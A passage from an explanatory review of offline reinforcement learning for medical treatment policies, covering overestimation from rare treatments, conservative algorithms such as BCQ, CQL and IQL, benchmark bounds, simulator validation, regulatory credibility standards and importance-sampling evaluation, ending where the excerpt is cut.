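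The evidence that the resulting policy would help patients is much weaker. Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' treatment of each patient departed from the policy, and found that larger departures went with slower recovery and more treatment. But the policy favours light treatment for mild cases. In the extreme case of a policy that never gives any drug, the distance from the policy would be the dose the doctor gave, so patients far from it would always have had more treatment and would usually have been sicker. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start but not for how their condition changed afterwards, and they describe their results as associations.

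The rating scale also reflects judgements about which outcomes are better. It gives 1 to patients who died after a rapid or possibly preventable decline, and 2 to those who died after a long, largely irreversible illness. The lower rating makes sense for judging care, because a preventable death is a worse failure, but it is doubtful as a measure of what patients want, since many people would prefer a quick death to a prolonged one. The scale also rates every survivor above everyone who died, including survivors with severe, unresolved complications. Doctors wrote the summaries, researchers designed the scale and a language model applied it, so patients' preferences affect the rating only if a doctor recorded them.

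### Looking for advice that doesn't change

Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records and found that the performance of RL algorithms varied greatly with the reward and the method of evaluation. A policy that chose treatments at random sometimes scored higher than the trained agents. A good result from a single combination of state, time step and reward is therefore weak evidence, especially if researchers tried several combinations and reported the best.

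Lu and colleagues suggest training agents under many reasonable settings and looking for patients for whom they all give the same advice. Doctors could then judge whether that advice is plausible, and epidemiologists could estimate its effect with more stable methods. This would filter out recommendations that depend on a random seed or an arbitrary time window, but not errors that the agents share, such as those caused by hidden confounding.

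## What happens when a policy picks treatments that the records rarely contain?

An agent that searches old records for the best treatment will often choose one that doctors rarely gave. This happens because the records contain many small groups of patients, and a small group can do very well by luck.

Suppose 80% of patients in some state survive whatever treatment they get. Doctors gave one treatment to 150 patients and ten others to six patients each. With 150 patients, the recorded survival rate will probably fall between 73% and 87%. With six patients, the chance that all survived is $0.8^6$, or 26%, so the chance that at least one of the ten rare treatments has no recorded deaths is 95%. The agent will choose such a treatment and predict that everyone who gets it will survive. Even if the rare treatments are worse, with 70% survival, at least one will have no recorded deaths 71% of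 the time.

Researchers call this problem *overestimation*. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of many is usually too high, and small samples produce the most extreme estimates.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis model, from 20,090 intensive-care admissions and found a case where it recommended a treatment doctors had rarely given. For patients in one state, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, and 148 of those 161 patients survived. The rebuilt model recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that combination only six times, and all six patients survived. But if the combination were only as good as usual care, all six would still survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is almost no evidence that it is better.

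The data's *support* is the set of state and treatment pairs that occur often enough to estimate. Researchers choose the cut-off. For example, treatments that doctors had given fewer than five times in a state were excluded from the AI Clinician. Keeping a policy within the support is also a practical way to meet the positivity condition for causal estimates.

Overestimation grows over a sequence of decisions because the agent learns each value partly from the highest estimate at the next step, as in fitted Q-iteration. If using the highest estimate adds one point of error at every step, the total error reaches 18 points over 20 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

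Neural networks add another source of error because they produce values even for treatments that never occur in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error *extrapolation error*. An agent that can experiment will try an overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but one that learns only from fixed records can't make this correction.

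The problem appeared in experiments with a simulated hopping robot. Two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data at the same time, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. An agent trained on an expert's actions also failed, because it soon began choosing actions that the expert had not taken.

### Staying close to what doctors did

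The simplest remedy is to forbid unusual treatments. In batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a model first estimates the probability $G(a \mid s)$ that doctors would choose treatment $a$ in state $s$. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted the method to a fixed list of actions. The agent picks the treatment with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy

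$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a \mid s)} > \tau$$

The agent can choose any treatment when the threshold $\tau$ is 0, and it imitates the doctors when $\tau$ is 1. In the state that Ji and colleagues found, doctors chose the rare combination 6 times and the usual care 161 times, a ratio of about 4%. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude the combination, along with every other treatment that doctors chose fewer than 17 times in that state.

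BCQ therefore can't choose a better treatment if doctors rarely tried it. It also doesn't fully protect against small samples, because the threshold is relative. If doctors gave the most common treatment in a state only ten times, a treatment they gave twice would pass. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proved that a simple version of the method does at least as well as the policy behind the data, but only when each action always has the same result, which isn't true of treatments given to patients.

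Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Bhattarai and colleagues tried on Alzheimer's records, allows every treatment but lowers the estimated value of unusual ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

Here $\mu$ describes the treatments that the agent currently favours, and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Training minimises this quantity, which lowers the estimated values of the treatments the agent favours and raises those of the treatments doctors chose. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the agent's policy is provably no higher than the true value.

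For a single decision, a policy that always picks a treatment doctors chose with probability $\beta$ has a penalty of $\alpha(1/\beta - 1)$. Doctors chose the rare combination in 6 of 632 cases, so its penalty is about $104\alpha$, compared with $2.9\alpha$ for usual care. If the value is the survival rate, the agent picks usual care once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.0008.

But CQL also undervalues treatments that really are better. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the gap between the estimated and true values grows as the policy moves away from the behaviour policy. For a fixed $\alpha$, a treatment that doctors choose 1% of the time gets the same penalty whether the records contain six such patients or 6,000. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there are more data, but researchers have to lower it themselves.

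Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of a treatment that is missing from the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over all treatments with a lopsided average over the ones that occurred. If $u$ is the difference between a treatment's value and the average, the method minimises

$$|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

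The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the treatment is worse than the average and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.9$, better treatments count nine times as much as worse ones. If doctors split their patients equally between treatments worth 70 and 90, the ordinary average is 80 and the lopsided one is 88, close to the maximum of 90.

If doctors gave the better treatment to only 1% of patients, however, the lopsided average would be 71.7. A lucky result in a few patients therefore has little influence, but so does a real improvement that few patients received. Raising $\tau$ to 0.99 would lift the average to 80 and make the method more sensitive to luck again. Kostrikov and colleagues average over patients' outcomes before comparing treatments, so that one patient's luck isn't mistaken for the effect of a good treatment. But with only six patients, the average can still be high by chance.

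In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) argues that CQL takes too much computing power and that IQL can end up merely copying clinicians. Wanjari instead adds a penalty to IQL that grows with the distance to the nearest recorded examples. On MIMIC-III sepsis data, the new policy's choices scored slightly higher than the clinicians' by its own value estimates, while IQL's scored slightly lower. These estimates are weak evidence because overestimation can distort them.

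The new policy also matched clinicians' final actions 86% of the time, compared with 75% for IQL. Wanjari counts this as a strength even for patients who died, reasoning that clinicians were responding to a crisis. But in some of those cases, clinicians may instead have been withdrawing treatment.

### Learning only what to avoid

Recognising a dangerous treatment may require much less information than finding the best one, which requires good estimates for all the alternatives. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, therefore trained an agent to find treatments to avoid. They define a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

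To estimate this risk, they use a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. If $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the best achievable value after treatment $a$, then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest possible probability of death after that treatment, even with ideal care from then on. A policy $\pi$ is safe in their sense if

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

A second network estimates the chance of recovery as a check.

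Fatemi and colleagues applied this to 19,611 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III. In the test group, 282 patients died and 2,660 survived. The networks flagged more than 12% of the treatments that patients received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If each patient in the test group contributed one treatment, the method would flag about 34 treatments among those who died and 16 among those who survived.

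The method doesn't try to identify the best treatment. It is also still prone to overestimation, because assuming "ideal care from then on" means taking another maximum over uncertain estimates. This error makes treatments look safer than they are, so the networks flag fewer dangerous treatments but also fewer safe ones. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably still extrapolate beyond the data, and they did not test them in another hospital or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

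The claim that the flagged treatments reduced patients' chances is harder to support. Doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply a few hours before the first flag, which could mean that the treatment did harm or that doctors were responding to a patient who was already getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors had similar organ-failure scores until then, but the two groups could still have differed in ways the scores don't measure, such as having an untreatable cancer. The "death" state also includes patients whom doctors took off life support, so some flags may reflect a decision to stop treatment.

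### Comparing simulated patients with real ones

Ji and colleagues looked for errors by reading individual cases. They selected patients for whom the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended unusually aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. For each patient, they simulated five rollouts and compared them with the real measurements and the doctors' notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, but the agent restarted both, which could have caused fluid to build up in her lungs. In two of the five rollouts, she left intensive care within four hours, and in most of the five she was still on vasopressors when she left. Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five rollouts, he was alive after 90 days,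 although the agent could adjust only his fluids and vasopressors.

Ji and colleagues chose these cases because they looked wrong, so the cases can't show how common such errors are. The researchers therefore checked all the data for three patterns.

Simulated patients can leave intensive care too early because of how the data were prepared. The dataset includes at most 20 four-hour steps per patient. If a patient was still in intensive care after that, the data preparation added their 90-day outcome right after the last step, as if the stay had ended there. The model's state doesn't include the step number, so the model spreads these artificial endings over the whole stay. For example, if 100 similar patients all stayed for exactly 20 steps, the model would learn a 5% chance of leaving at every step, and nearly a fifth of simulated patients would leave within 16 hours.

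Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had most rarely chosen the treatment the agent recommended. The records contained an average of 6.4 examples of the recommended treatment per state, compared with 154.5 of the most common one. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the agent recommended a vasopressor in 87, with a large dose in 49.

Chance could explain much of this pattern. Of the 25 possible treatments, 20 include a vasopressor. If usual care doesn't include one, a random choice among the other 24 treatments would include a vasopressor 83% of the time, and about half the doses would be large. The agent's choices look similar to random ones, although some treatments had too few examples to be available in every state.

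Among real patients who were discharged and survived, 4.9% received a vasopressor in their last four-hour window, compared with 52.8% in the rollouts. The records store the highest dose in each window, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last window still appears to have been discharged on it. The agent then treated discharge on a vasopressor as a route to survival. Limiting the agent to common treatments would remove some of these recommendations, but the mistaken discharges would remain in the model.

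### A benchmark that has to invent outcomes

The same difficulty affects the tests for comparing algorithms. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turns the records of about 17,000 patients into a ready-made MDP, so that researchers can test algorithms without handling medical records. The MDP largely follows the design of the AI Clinician. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's score is the probability that a simulated patient survives.

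Choudhary and colleagues estimate transition probabilities only for treatments that doctors gave more than 20 times in a state. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, found that 2,238 of 17,825 pairs of state and treatment passed that threshold, or about three treatments per state. The benchmark has to use made-up effects for the other 15,587 pairs.

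By default, the software uses the *mean rule*, which gives an unsupported treatment the average effect of the supported treatments in the same state. If three supported treatments lead to survival rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, the rule assigns 80% to every unsupported treatment, including a dose that no doctor would consider. The software also offers a *terminate rule*, under which any unsupported treatment kills the patient immediately.

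Under the mean rule, a policy that chooses at random scores 0.780 and the estimated clinician policy scores 0.782. Under the terminate rule, they score 0.008 and 0.416. The random policy does nearly as well as the clinician policy under the mean rule because that rule turns most random choices into the average of what doctors usually do. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

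For the clinicians, we also have the survival rate in the records, 77%, which is close to the mean rule's figure and far from 0.416. But we can't tell from this what would happen if another policy gave the same rare treatments to different patients.

### Bounding the unknown

Alif and colleagues asked what the supported pairs imply about a policy, whatever the truth about the other pairs. Let $J_{\text{term}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$ be the scores of policy $\pi$ under the two rules, and $J^*(\pi)$ its score if the unsupported treatments had their true effects. They prove that

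$$J_{\text{term}}(\pi) \le J^*(\pi) \le J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$$

The lower bound always holds, because no treatment can be worse than immediate death. The upper bound requires an assumption that they call *no hidden benefit*. Let $U(s')$ be the probability of survival from state $s'$ if the patient follows the policy under the mean rule. For every unsupported treatment $a$ that the policy might choose in state $s$, the assumption is that

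$$\sum_{s'} p^*(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s') \le \sum_{s'} p_{\text{mean}}(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s')$$

where $p^*$ gives the true probabilities and $p_{\text{mean}}$ the invented ones. In words, using a rare treatment once and then continuing with the policy is no better than the average result of using the supported treatments.

Without this assumption, every patient who gets an unsupported treatment might survive, so the upper bound becomes $J_{\text{term}}(\pi) + p_\pi$, where $p_\pi$ is the probability that a patient gets at least one such treatment.

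| Policy | Chance of an unsupported treatment | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Upper bound without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy within the support | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, limited to the support | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| IQL | 1.5% | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| CQL | 3.6% | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
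| Random | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One policy certainly beats another within the benchmark if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues call such a comparison *certified*. For example, BCQ limited to the support beats CQL, because its lower bound of 0.803 is above CQL's upper bound of 0.798. Ordinary BCQ ranks third of 19 policies under the mean rule, but its lower bound of 0.705 is too low to certify that it beats any of the others.

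Alif and colleagues then compared policies from 20 learning methods. Under the assumption of no hidden benefit, 72.9% of all pairs are certified, but most of those pairs contain two policies that never use an unsupported treatment, so the invented effects don't matter. Among pairs in which at least one policy might use an unsupported treatment, 46.3% are certified with the assumption and only 6.6% without it.

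The assumption is plausible when a treatment is rare because doctors avoid it as dangerous, but less so when it is rare because it is new or because doctors reserve it for the few patients it suits. It also rules out finding an unusual treatment that works better than standard care, which many researchers hope to do with RL.

Small violations change the results. If rare treatments have a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit, the certified share falls from 46.3% to 24.9%. For ordinary BCQ, that tenth would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points.

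### When the supported estimates are wrong too

The bounds treat the probabilities for supported treatments as exact, but a treatment can count as supported with only 21 examples. If 80% of patients survive with it, an estimate from 21 patients will typically be off by about nine percentage points.

To see how much this matters, Alif and colleagues built similar benchmarks from systems whose true probabilities they knew. The systems were the sepsis simulator that Oberst and Sontag had used and randomly generated decision problems called Garnet MDPs. When the supported probabilities were exact, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons in the sepsis simulator was wrong. The proof guarantees 110,330 of these without any assumption, so only the other 41,907 were a real test.

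When they estimated the supported probabilities from simulated records, as a real benchmark must, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong in the sepsis simulator and 9.2% in the Garnet problems. Most of the errors in the sepsis simulator came from comparisons between two policies that never left the support. Of these certified comparisons, 14.4% were wrong, compared with at most 2.7% when at least one policy could leave the support.

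In one version of the sepsis benchmark, five methods that kept to treatments well supported by the records had average estimated scores of 0.444 to 0.453, compared with 0.440 for IQL. Their true scores were 0.364 to 0.422, below IQL's 0.431, and all 89 of their certified wins over IQL were wrong. These methods had probably exploited lucky estimates, as an agent does when it picks a treatment because all six patients who received it survived. Keeping to supported treatments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

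Alif and colleagues widened the intervals for seven of the benchmarks by resampling the simulated records to estimate uncertainty. This cut the error rate from 11.0% to 2.4% but certified only about half of all pairs. A stricter method with a formal 95% guarantee certified none.

Even these intervals don't cover errors in the choice of patient state. When the researchers left diabetes out of the state in one sepsis benchmark, the share of certified comparisons that were wrong rose from 7.5% to 43.7%. Unsupported treatments could have improved the best policy in that benchmark by at most 0.001, so the rule for filling in those treatments was not the main cause.

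## How can a simulator be checked against real outcomes?

Researchers could count the wrong comparisons in the sepsis benchmark because they had built the simulated disease and knew its true probabilities. Nobody knows those probabilities for real patients, so a simulator's forecasts have to be tested against what happened to them. Some of these tests are much more demanding than others, and a simulator can pass several and still produce the wrong treatment recommendation.

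### A perfect forecast and the wrong ranking

Suppose a disease has an early and a late stage, and doctors always give drug A in the early stage and drug B in the late one. Patients lose 2 points a year on a memory test in the early stage and 4 in the late stage. A learned simulator attributes this difference entirely to the drugs. In fact, the late disease is more aggressive, and B is the better drug in both stages:

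| Stage | Drug | Actual loss per year | Simulator's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A (usual care) | 2 | 2 |
| Early | B | 1 | 4 |
| Late | A | 6 | 2 |
| Late | B (usual care) | 4 | 4 |

The simulator is exactly right about every patient in the records, because none of them took drug B early or drug A late. Recording the disease stage doesn't help, since the stage and the drug always change together.

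An agent trained in this simulator would give A throughout. For a patient who spends three years in each stage, it would predict a loss of 12 points. The patient would actually lose 24, compared with 18 under usual care and 15 with B throughout.

### Checks under usual care

The most basic check tests the simulator on patients whose records were not used in training. Liventsev and colleagues mention one common measure, the average error in predicting the next state from the present one, but the faulty simulator would get a perfect score on it.

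Short forecasts can even hide a failure to predict the disease at all. ALPACA's untreated patients lose about 0.04 memory points every six months, while measurement error alone makes two scores from the same person differ by about 0.42. If everyone declined at the same six-month rate, a simulator that predicted no change would have a typical error of 0.422 points, compared with 0.420 for one that predicted every decline exactly.

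If a simulator is well *calibrated*, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk of death will die. But if half of the patients have a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk, a simulator that assigns 30% to everyone is still calibrated. If a treatment is worth its side effects only when the risk is above 20%, an agent using this simulator would treat everyone, including the half who would be better off without it.

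Liu and colleagues suggest further tests of uncertainty. One is to remove information about the patient and check that the forecasts become less certain. Another is to check that rare but serious outcomes still appear in the forecasts, since a forecast of moderate illness describes neither possibility for a patient who will either recover or die.

Long rollouts test whether errors build up when the simulator uses its own predictions as inputs. In these tests, patients leaving the study can hide a mistake. Suppose 50 people lose 1 point a year and another 50 lose 3. After five years, all the slow decliners still attend, but only 20 of the fast ones do. The average recorded loss is 7.9 points, although the average for all 100 people is 10. A simulator that learned from the people who stayed could predict 7.9 and appear accurate.

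Checking a simulator's forecasts against outcomes in another cohort tests whether it has learned something peculiar to one place. Liventsev and colleagues point out that MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database, comes from a single hospital in Boston, so simulators trained on it probably inherit the biases of its patient population. But the faulty simulator would pass this test in any hospital where doctors gave A early and B late. If a second hospital follows the same guidelines, its data will add more patients but not the missing treatments.

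### Checks when treatment changes

Suppose one clinic starts giving B in the early stage. The simulator predicts that patients will lose 4 points a year, but they lose only 1, which reveals the error. A new guideline or a drug shortage could provide a similar test if researchers train the simulator only on records from before the change. They would also have to rule out other changes during the same period, such as better nursing, as the cause of the difference.

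Passing this test supports only the part of the simulator that the test examines. Suppose the researchers correct the forecast for B in the early stage, so that three of the four rows in the table are right, but the simulator still wrongly predicts a loss of 2 points a year for A in the late stage. An agent would then give B early and A late, and the simulator would predict a loss of 9 points over the six years. The patient would actually lose 21, which is still worse than usual care.

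Some simulators can't predict the effect of unusual treatment. Liventsev and colleagues describe *confirmation bias*, in which developers build a simulator that rewards accepted practice and penalises alternatives. Their example is Virtu-ALS, a program for training emergency staff. If a student breaks the protocol, the program records and explains the mistake but doesn't carry out the student's decision. This design makes sense for teaching, but an agent couldn't learn from the program whether a different protocol would work better.

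### Reproducing a randomised trial

A randomised trial offers a stronger test because it assigns treatments at random. Researchers create virtual patients who resemble the participants, simulate each group's assigned treatment over the same follow-up period and compare the results with those of the trial.

Researchers need to check both the outcomes the simulator predicts for each group and the difference between groups. Suppose 20% of patients die in the control group and 15% in the treatment group. A simulator that predicts 19% and 18% is within three percentage points for each group, but it misses four-fifths of the benefit. One that predicts 30% and 25% gets the difference right but overestimates the risk of death in each group by ten percentage points.

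The trial's estimate of the benefit is also uncertain. With 500 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 9.7 percentage points, so simulators that predicted benefits of one point and nine points would both be consistent with the trial.

Some simulators can't be checked against a trial's main outcome because they don't model it. Raising the drug strengths in the HIV simulator used by Ernst and colleagues would bring its virus levels closer to those in the SMART trial. But the trial's main outcome was opportunistic disease or death, and the simulator's equations include neither.

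A trial used to build a simulator can't also be an independent test of it. Xie and colleagues fitted their prostate cancer model to patients on adaptive and continuous treatment, so reproducing the difference between those groups would mainly show that the fitting had worked. *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* (Karampelesis, Denazis and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented dataset to illustrate how an MDP could set drug doses for older people with breast cancer. Such an example can explain a method, but it has no real outcomes to compare with the predictions.

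The HealthFormer study compared its simulator's predicted treatment effects with the results of separate trials, which is a much more relevant test than forecasting usual care. However, those trials had already been published, and researchers who know the results can adjust a simulator, or choose which comparisons to report, until the predictions match. A forecast is more convincing if researchers publish it before the trial's results come out, along with the virtual patients' characteristics, the expected result in each group and the largest error they would accept.

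A simulator that correctly predicted several trials could still be wrong about combinations of treatments that the trials didn't test. Suppose 20% of untreated patients die, compared with 15% on one drug and 16% on another. A simulator could match both results and, by multiplying the relative risks, predict a death rate of 12% for patients who take both drugs. If the drugs interact dangerously, the real rate might be 22%. An agent trained to minimize the predicted risk would choose this pair. The 16 drug classes in ALPACA form 120 possible pairs, not counting larger combinations or different orders of treatment, so trials could test only a small fraction of what the agent can choose.

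### Credibility for a particular use

How much checking a simulator needs depends on what people will do with it. Engineers who simulate medical devices decide this using a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40), which was still current in June 2026. According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, its main principle is that the evidence required for a model should match the risk of using it.

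The developer first states a *question of interest*, such as whether an implant will crack under the heaviest expected load. The *context of use* then specifies how the model will help answer it and what other evidence people will use. *Model risk* depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model is therefore credible only for a particular use and may need much more evidence for another.

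The standard also separates *verification*, which checks whether the software solves the equations correctly, from *validation*, which checks whether the model matches real observations. All the checks described so far are forms of validation. As an example of verification, suppose cells die at a rate of 0.5 per day, so 60.7% should remain after one day. A program that calculates the whole day in one step gets 50%, while one that uses hourly steps gets 60.3%.

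The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its final guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). In a 2024 webinar on the guidance, the FDA's Pras Pathmanathan said the standard implicitly assumes that developers will validate a model with controlled laboratory experiments. Such experiments work well for objects like the blood pump to which Morrison and colleagues apply the framework, or the artificial knee component in ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026). Engineers can load a knee component until it breaks, but doctors can't deliberately give patients bad treatments to see whether a simulator predicts the harm.

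The FDA guidance therefore accepts other evidence, including comparisons with data from patients. One option is to compare a group of virtual patients with a real population, without matching each virtual patient to a person. This suits the virtual cohorts that researchers use for diabetes, but it can miss errors in how patients' characteristics combine. A cohort could have the right ranges of body weight and insulin sensitivity, yet assign low sensitivity to the kind of people who are actually very sensitive. An agent trained on that cohort might learn to give those people too much insulin.

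### Which rules apply to a learned simulator?

The FDA's device guidance covers models built from physical or biological principles, such as the equations for type 1 diabetes. It excludes models based only on machine learning, so it wouldn't apply to a simulator like ALPACA. For a hybrid model, it covers only the part built from physical or biological principles.

The FDA proposed a similar approach for AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The approach has seven steps, from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The first three, which end with an assessment of model risk, draw on V&V 40.

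One of the FDA's examples involves a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to decide who can safely go home. The FDA rates this as high risk because the decision would depend on the model alone and a mistake could leave someone without emergency care.

In another example, an AI system checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake would again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch. This separate check reduces the AI system's influence, so the FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

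The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in mid-2026. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. In November, the FDA called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has adopted a broader document, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), which took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026. It was developed by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common standards for medicines. M15 also adapts ideas from V&V 40, but it explicitly covers both disease-progression models and machine learning. It encourages developers to test models on independent data and notes that this can be essential for some uses. It also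 recommends writing down the analysis plan and success criteria in advance, which would make it harder to adjust a simulator until it reproduced a known trial.

The EMA is preparing more detailed advice in its *Guideline on assessment and reporting of mechanistic models*. A public consultation in 2025 drew 172 comments from ten stakeholders, but the guideline had not taken effect as of July 2026.

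M15 and the FDA's draft on AI both cover evidence for decisions about drugs. Software that recommends treatment to doctors may count as a medical device, a question the FDA's draft leaves to other guidance. None of these documents therefore fully covers a learned simulator used to train a treatment policy, although their way of assessing risk still applies.

### What a treatment policy would need

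A company might use a simulator to choose which of three insulin doses to test in a trial. A bad choice could waste money and harm some participants, but the trial would provide separate evidence before doctors used the dose widely. If the same simulator trains a policy that sets patients' doses, its errors can affect treatment directly.

In the webinar, Pathmanathan explained that a simulation has high influence if it alone determines a patient's therapy, and less if a clinician also uses other information. A sepsis policy that set doses by itself would therefore be high risk. A doctor's approval would reduce the risk only if the doctor could judge the advice independently, as the manufacturer does by measuring the vials. A doctor may recognise an obviously excessive dose, but can't easily judge a combination that almost nobody has tried.

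Training a policy also makes a simulator's rare errors more important, because an agent tends to choose treatments whose benefits the simulator overestimates. Trial designers can decide which treatments to simulate and check the simulator for those. Researchers who train a policy need to check the simulator again after each training run, for the treatments the policy chooses and the patients it chooses them for.

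Applying the regulators' principles to such a policy would lead to several requests:

- **Tests of the whole program.** Verification should include the reward and the rules for ending a simulation. In ALPACA, correct code for predicting memory wouldn't prevent an agent from gaining by ending simulations early.
- **Evidence about changed treatment.** Accurate forecasts of usual care wouldn't be enough. The developers would need to show that the simulator predicts the effects of the treatments the policy prefers, ideally by forecasting a randomised trial before it reports.
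- **Tests of other plausible models.** M15 asks developers to consider alternatives to their main assumptions. For a policy, this means retraining the agent with different constants and equations to see whether its advice changes.
- **A limit on error, set in advance.** The limit should depend on how wrong the simulator could be before the advice became harmful.

The invented drug from the first section shows how to set that limit. The model predicted a yearly risk of progression of 0.10 on treatment, and the drug was worth its side effects if the true risk was below about 0.18. If the risk estimated from real outcomes were between 0.06 and 0.15, the estimate would be imprecise but good enough to support prescribing the drug. A range of 0.06 to 0.22 would not be good enough, even though it also contains the model's prediction, because the true risk could then be above 0.18.

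A policy for intensive care may cover hundreds of patient states, so researchers can't check every recommendation this way. They could start with the states where the policy differs most from usual care, because the records provide the least evidence there and an error in the simulator would change treatment the most.

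## Can old records show whether a new policy would help patients?

*Off-policy evaluation* (OPE) uses the outcomes of doctors' past decisions to estimate how patients would fare under a different policy. One approach gives extra weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends. Another fits a model of long-term outcomes and uses it to calculate the policy's value. The best-documented examples of how each approach can fail come from sepsis research.

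### Giving extra weight to patients who followed the policy

The first approach is *importance sampling*. If $G_i$ is the return in patient $i$'s record, the estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $T_i$ is the number of decisions for patient $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. A patient gets more weight if the new policy was more likely than the doctors to choose the treatments that the patient received.

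Most learned policies recommend a single treatment in each state, so a patient's weight falls to zero if the doctor chooses a different treatment even once. If doctors take the recommended action with probability 0.7 at each of ten steps, about 28 in 1,000 patients will be treated as the policy recommends throughout ($0.7^{10} = 0.028$). Each of them gets a weight of about 35, and the other 972 get a weight of zero.

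Patients whose treatment matches the new policy throughout become much rarer as the number of decisions grows. A three-day stay contains 18 four-hour steps. If doctors have an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, only about four patients in a million will be treated as it recommends for the whole stay, so a database of 17,000 admissions would probably contain none.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be absurd. If 33 of the 1,000 patients happened to follow the ten-step policy and 30 of them survived, the estimated survival rate would be 30 × 35/1,000, or 105%. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

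$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives 30/33, or 91%. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows.

The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would provide the same amount of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

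The effective sample size for 28 patients with equal weights is 28. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the others have weights of 1, it falls to 1.6. Even with equal weights, a survival estimate from 28 patients will typically be off by about eight percentage points if the true rate is 80%.

Importance sampling requires positivity, meaning that doctors sometimes make the choices the policy would make. It also requires the correct probabilities of those choices, which researchers have to estimate from the records. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the result depends critically on how precise these estimates are. Suppose that, for the sickest patients, doctors make the policy's choice with probability 0.7 at each of ten steps, but researchers estimate 0.65. Each of these patients whose treatment matches the policy at every step then gets a weight of 74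 instead of 35, so the sickest patients count about twice as much as they should.

### Estimating the value one step at a time

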